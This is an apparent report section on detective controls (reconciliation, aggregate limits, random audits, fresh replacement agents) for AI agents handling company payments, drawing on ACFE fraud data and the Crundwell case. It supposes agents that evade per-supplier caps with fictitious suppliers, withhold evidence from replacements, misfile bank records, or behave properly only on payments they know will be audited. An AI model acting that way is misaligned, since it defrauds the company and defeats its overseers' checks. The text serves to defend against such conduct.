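A spa could write a rule about pregnancy and water temperature, but a general assistant would need a rule for every such conflict, and *SEAM* alone contains 150, from medication to expired consent. A more promising approach is to have a separate checker judge whether it is safe to proceed just before the irreversible step. When Zhou and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all the relevant pages together and asked it to make this judgment, it reliably distinguished the harmful version from the harmless one. In real use, someone would have to decide which pages were relevant, and false alarms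 could outnumber correct ones, as with any check for rare events. Copying the facts into the user's instructions might also work, but giving text from web pages the user's authority makes prompt injection easier.

Bhattarai and Vu, who argue strongly for gates outside the model, accept that a gate does not prevent this kind of harm, and they assign the problem to alignment. A person with permission to send email can send a cruel or misleading one, and so can an agent. The *SEAM* results suggest that models' own judgment is not yet reliable enough to prevent such harm alone, at least in the models that acted most readily. A company can also act from outside the model by making each permitted step smaller and easier to reverse. A spa might hold new bookings for an hour before confirming them, and an accounts department might release large payments the next morning, so that a person has time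 to notice a mistake that no rule covers.

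## Reconciliation, aggregate limits and audit

Accountants assume that some errors and thefts will get past preventive rules, so they also use *detective controls*, which are checks for harm that has already happened. Someone compares the company's records with the bank's, counts the stock, adds up many small payments, or takes over a colleague's job for two weeks. These checks can use evidence that didn't exist when the agent acted, such as an empty shelf or a complaint from an unpaid supplier. But by then the money may be gone. In the ACFE survey of fraud cases, 56% of the victims recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything.

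### Bank statements, stock counts and outside confirmation

*Reconciliation* means comparing two records of the same thing and explaining every difference. For example, an accountant checks the cash ledger against the bank statement each month for payments that appear in only one. A stock count compares the inventory records with what is on the shelves. *Confirmation* means asking an outside party directly, as when an auditor asks a supplier how much the company owes it.

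Three-way matching compares documents that may all come from one dishonest party. These checks bring in evidence from somewhere else, and they catch different things:

| What went wrong | Bank statement | Stock count | Letter to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment went out twice, but the ledger shows it once | Shows two payments | No help | Supplier reports an overpayment |
| Someone replaced a real supplier's account number with a thief's | Amounts agree | No help, since the goods arrived | Supplier reports that it is unpaid |
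| A fictitious supplier billed for goods | Amounts agree | Goods are missing | The thief confirms the debt |
| A fictitious supplier billed for consulting | Amounts agree | Nothing to count | The thief confirms the debt |

Checking the bank statement against the company's own records would not expose the fictitious supplier, because the company actually paid $4,900 twelve times and both records show it. A stock count would expose the scheme, unless the agent had also recorded the gloves as used. A letter to the supplier would fail if the auditor took the address from the supplier register, because the agent put it there. For the consulting invoices, the auditor would do better to ask the employee who supposedly received the advice.

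Whoever makes the payments shouldn't also reconcile the accounts. In 7% of the ACFE's cases, the perpetrator had forced or altered an account reconciliation. When an agent makes the payments, the bank should send its records straight to the checker, for instance through a read-only data feed. If the records arrive in a mailbox that the paying agent manages, the agent could misfile or withhold them.

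A program can match amounts, dates and account numbers, so the comparison doesn't need a language model. A model is more useful for explaining the remaining differences. This is also the riskiest place to use one, because a fluent but wrong explanation can lead to a case being closed when a person should have investigated it.

### Cash deposits that count as one

US banks have to report large cash transactions to the government. A customer can try to avoid the report by depositing $9,000 in the morning and another $9,000 in the afternoon, since each deposit is below the threshold. This is called *structuring*, and the law deals with it in two ways.

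FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, explains that a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if they total more than $10,000 in a business day and the bank knows they are by or for the same person. The regulations, as printed by the US Government Publishing Office (GPO, 2013), also forbid structuring transactions, such as by splitting up a deposit, "for the purpose of evading" the reports required above that amount.

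A bank can add up deposits only if it can link them to a common identity. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 in his own account and $6,000 in his employer's later that day. Because the bank knows that the same man made both deposits, they count as $11,000. The bank must record how it verified his identity, such as a driver's license number, and according to FFIEC it may not just write "known customer".

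An aggregate limit also needs a time window. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, uses one business day. It counts weekend deposits as arriving on the next business day, so Saturday and Sunday don't add separate allowances. It also counts all of a bank's domestic branches together, so visiting another branch doesn't add one either. A separate rule in the GPO edition, for businesses that receive large cash payments, groups payments by the transaction they relate to, and its worked example includes payments made more than a month apart.

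Finally, the bank has to report the deposit but doesn't have to refuse it, so an honest shopkeeper who banks $11,000 in takings loses very little. A company can set its threshold for reporting payments much lower than its threshold for blocking them, because a false alarm takes up a reader's time but doesn't leave a supplier unpaid.

The daily rule doesn't combine deposits made on different days, such as $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. The ban still covers them if the customer split the money to avoid a report, but somebody has to infer that purpose from the pattern. A gate can't test for purpose, but a reviewer can at least notice twelve payments of $4,900 under a limit of $5,000.

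The same approach helps when an agent evades a per-recipient cap by paying twelve false suppliers, each with its own bank account. The company may not know who owns those accounts, but its log records which agent registered each supplier. Suppose a program totals each month's payments to all the suppliers that one party registered, and sends a report to a person when the total passes $10,000. The third payment brings the total to $14,700 and triggers the report.

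If one agent registers every supplier, honest new suppliers will trigger reports too. The company can then group payments in other ways, such as by postal address, phone number or approver. A reviewer who thinks of a new grouping in June can apply it to payments made in March, but a gate can only use groupings chosen before the payment.

### Auditing one payment in twenty

A random audit doesn't depend on anyone guessing what a fraud will look like. Suppose an auditor examines each payment with probability *p*, recognizes a false one with probability *d* after examining it, and the scheme consists of *n* false payments. If the choices are independent, the chance that every false payment escapes is

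(1 − *pd*)ⁿ

The fictitious supplier has twelve false payments (*n* = 12). If an auditor checks 5% of payments and recognizes every false one checked, the chance of finding none of the twelve is 0.95¹², or 54%. The chance of finding exactly one is 34%, and the chance of finding two or more is 12%. On average, 11.4 of the twelve go undetected.

An auditor who finds one false payment will presumably check everything else that went to the same supplier, so the 46% chance of finding at least one matters more. To raise it to 95%, the company would have to audit about 22% of its payments. With a 5% audit, the chance reaches 95% only after 59 false payments, when the company has lost $289,100. If the auditor fails to recognize one in five of the false payments they audit, the chance that all twelve go undetected rises from 54% to 61%.

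It may be better to investigate new suppliers than to sample payments. If the company adds ten suppliers a month, one person can investigate all ten, using contact details from outside the register. That is probably less work than auditing 5% of 10,000 payments, since 500 audits at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours.

A second agent is fast enough to check all 10,000 payments, but it may be less likely to catch the fraud than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that each check is an independent chance to detect it. A model that accepts the first false delivery record will probably accept the other eleven for the same reason. Because of these correlated errors, twelve checks may be little better than one. If the second agent sees only records that the first agent wrote, checking every payment could be less effective than having a person visit the warehouse for one payment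 in twenty. Checking every payment is more useful when the second agent has better evidence, such as the warehouse's own scanner data.

The selection of payments to audit also has to be unpredictable, because an agent that knew which ones an auditor would examine could behave properly on just those. A program that the agents can't read should make the selection after the payments have gone out.

Audits may also deter staff from committing fraud. The ACFE argues that active efforts to detect fraud make them expect to be caught. There is no reason to expect audits to deter an agent that is making an honest mistake, and it would be unwise to assume they deter an agent with a goal of its own. A company should probably value audits of agents only for what they find.

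### How 2,402 frauds came to light

The ACFE ran its latest survey from July to September 2025. It received 10,276 responses from certified fraud examiners and could use 2,402 of them. Each examiner described the largest insider fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible.

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15%, management review 13%, and account reconciliation about 5%. But the frauds uncovered by reconciliation had lasted a median of only 8 months, compared with 12 months for tips and 24 months when the police told the victim. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months and $1.115 million for those that lasted more than five years.

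A company that replaces its clerks with agents has fewer people to notice and report fraud. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they uncovered roughly a quarter of all the frauds. The company can still get tips from customers, who supplied 21%, and vendors, who supplied 11%, but only if their complaints reach a person. An agent that answers suppliers' emails may receive the complaints about its own payments.

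About half of the frauds involved more than one perpetrator:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

Groups took more money in the same time. The ACFE attributes this to accomplices being able to get around controls together, which seems likely, although a large fraud may also need more people. Separation of duties forces a thief to find an accomplice, and judging by these figures, many do. Some accomplices were vendors or customers, and median losses were higher in those cases than when employees colluded with one another. Dividing duties among staff does little to stop a dishonest supplier, so the company still needs to check transactions afterwards.

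The survey also compares victims that had a given control with victims that didn't:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% |
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% |
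| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% |

The result for codes of conduct is a reason not to read this as a ranking of what works. A code of conduct is unlikely to halve the amount staff steal. Organizations that have one probably also tend to have other controls and more careful managers. Size could matter too. Among victim organizations with at least 100 employees, 32% used job rotation or compulsory leave, compared with only 8% of smaller ones.

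Another problem is that the survey data exclude frauds that controls prevented. Suppose there would be five thefts without a control, of $10,000, $20,000, $50,000, $200,000 and $500,000. The median is $50,000. If a control prevents the two smallest, the median rises to $200,000, and the control appears to have made things worse. Conversely, a control that exposes more small thefts lowers the median without preventing any thefts.

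To measure a control's effect, researchers would need to include organizations that had no fraud and, ideally, assign the control at random. This is difficult with real companies but much easier with agents. A company could run copies of the same agent on the same simulated books, some with a surprise audit and some without, and compare the losses.

### Rita Crundwell's leave

Rita Crundwell became comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, in 1983. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012), she handled all of the city's finances until her arrest in April 2012. She stole $53.7 million.

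The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years* describes how Crundwell moved city money into a secret account. She opened the account in the city's name in December 1990, and only she controlled it. She moved money between the city's real accounts, then into the secret one. On September 8, 2009, for example, she wrote city checks for $150,000 and $200,000 and deposited both in the city's capital development account. Later that day, she wrote a $350,000 check from that account, payable to "Treasurer", and deposited it in the secret account. She used $225,000 of the money to pay for a horse.

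She created 159 false invoices from the State of Illinois to satisfy the city's auditors. The $350,000 invoice was for a sewer project. When the city ran short of money, she blamed the economy and late payments from the state.

Crundwell also collected the city's mail, so nobody else saw the statements for the secret account. When she was away, a relative or another employee picked up the mail and set hers aside. In 2011, she took twelve weeks of unpaid leave on top of her four weeks of paid vacation, and another employee took over her duties. The replacement asked for all the city's bank statements and found an account the mayor had never heard of. The replacement told the mayor, who went to the authorities.

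The details show why compulsory leave works when it does. Crundwell's absences were not enough on their own, because someone sorted the mail for her. The fraud came out when another person did her job and obtained statements that she had not filtered. (Refusing to take vacations is among the warning signs that the ACFE associates with the longest frauds.)

The replacement asked for *all* the statements, which also mattered because reconciling only the known accounts might have found nothing wrong. The $350,000 left a real city account and had an invoice to explain it. The auditors could have asked the state to confirm the invoice, and the state would have had no record of it.

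Late detection was expensive. By the time she was sentenced to 19 years and 7 months in prison, sales of her property had brought in about $12.4 million, less than a quarter of what she stole.

### A fresh agent in place of leave

An agent never goes on leave, so a company has to arrange the equivalent. Starting a new session isn't enough if it has the same model, instructions and notes. A better substitute would have none of the first agent's notes and would get its evidence directly from the bank, the warehouse and the suppliers. Preferably, it would also run on a different model with instructions from a different administrator. If the first agent writes the handover, it can withhold evidence from the substitute, as Crundwell's relative did with the mail.

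Agents have one advantage over people here, because the original can keep working while its replacement repeats the job. The replacement could process last month's invoices, with its payments staged and then discarded, and a program could list every case where the two agents decided differently.

Suppose the first agent misread an email and saved a note that a manager had waived delivery checks for one supplier. It has paid that supplier without checking ever since. The replacement doesn't have the note, so it asks for a delivery record, and the difference appears on the list. The list will also contain false alarms, because the replacement doesn't know about genuine exceptions either.

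This wouldn't catch a mistake that both agents make. It also wouldn't catch the fictitious supplier if the replacement trusted the register, because the supplier is registered and has matching delivery records. The replacement should therefore recheck what everyone takes for granted, including which suppliers exist, which accounts are open and which approvals are still in force. Like the employee in Dixon, it should ask for everything in the company's name, which for an agent includes cloud services, digital wallets and access tokens as well as bank accounts.

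### Losses before the monthly close

Most companies close their books once a month. That interval fits human fraud, which tends to be slow. In the ACFE's cases, billing schemes cost the victim a median of $6,400 a month. At that rate, it would take more than nine months to lose the $58,800 that an agent could send to the fictitious supplier in twelve payments within minutes.

A limit on spending and a schedule of checks can together bound the loss. If *L* is the most that can go out per day, *T* is the number of days between checks, and *R* is the number of days it takes to finish a check and stop the agent, the loss is at most

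*L* × (*T* + *R*)

provided that the check would find the fraud. Suppose the gate limits payments to all recently added suppliers to a combined $10,000 a day:

| Schedule | Days between checks | Days to finish and act | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 30 | 5 | $350,000 |
| Weekly | 7 | 1 | $80,000 |
| Daily | 1 | 1 | $20,000 |

A stock count reveals a fictitious supplier, which a comparison of the ledger with the bank's records misses. A program can make that comparison every day at almost no cost, but few companies could count a whole warehouse daily. They could instead count only the goods from recently added suppliers.

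The company can also count the stock before a payment is due, so that the count prevents a loss instead of revealing it afterwards. If a new supplier's invoice allows thirty days, an employee can use that time to check that the gloves exist, and the supplier still gets paid on time.

These controls work less well for secrets. If an agent emails the salary file to an outsider, no bank or supplier statement will show the loss. An auditor may find the email in the log, but can't get the information back.

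### Guidance from COSO and the FCA

COSO's February 2026 paper on generative AI distinguishes between relying on an AI system and redoing its work, a distinction that applies directly to audits. If a manager redoes only a sample of the system's matches, the size of the sample matters, as in any random audit. The origin of the documents also matters, since a manager could have repeated the matching on Crundwell's 159 invoices and found nothing wrong.

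The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for AI agents on November 24, 2026, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the AI system. The firm has to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. A monthly close can't provide real-time control, so a firm that relies on one will need faster controls for its agents.

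The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. A firm should work out how to tell that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. If a customer's three agents each make a payment and the firm treats them as three customers, it can't apply a limit to the total. US banks face a similar problem with cash deposits, which they can't add up without a common identity. Albu adds that firms should consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

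*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator wants clear limits on agents and has described good and poor practice for firms. *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that separate advice to consumers describes several ways of giving an agent authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within set limits. Approving each transaction can cause approval fatigue. Set limits avoid this, but they protect customers only if they cap total spending as well as each payment, and if customers read their bank statements afterwards.
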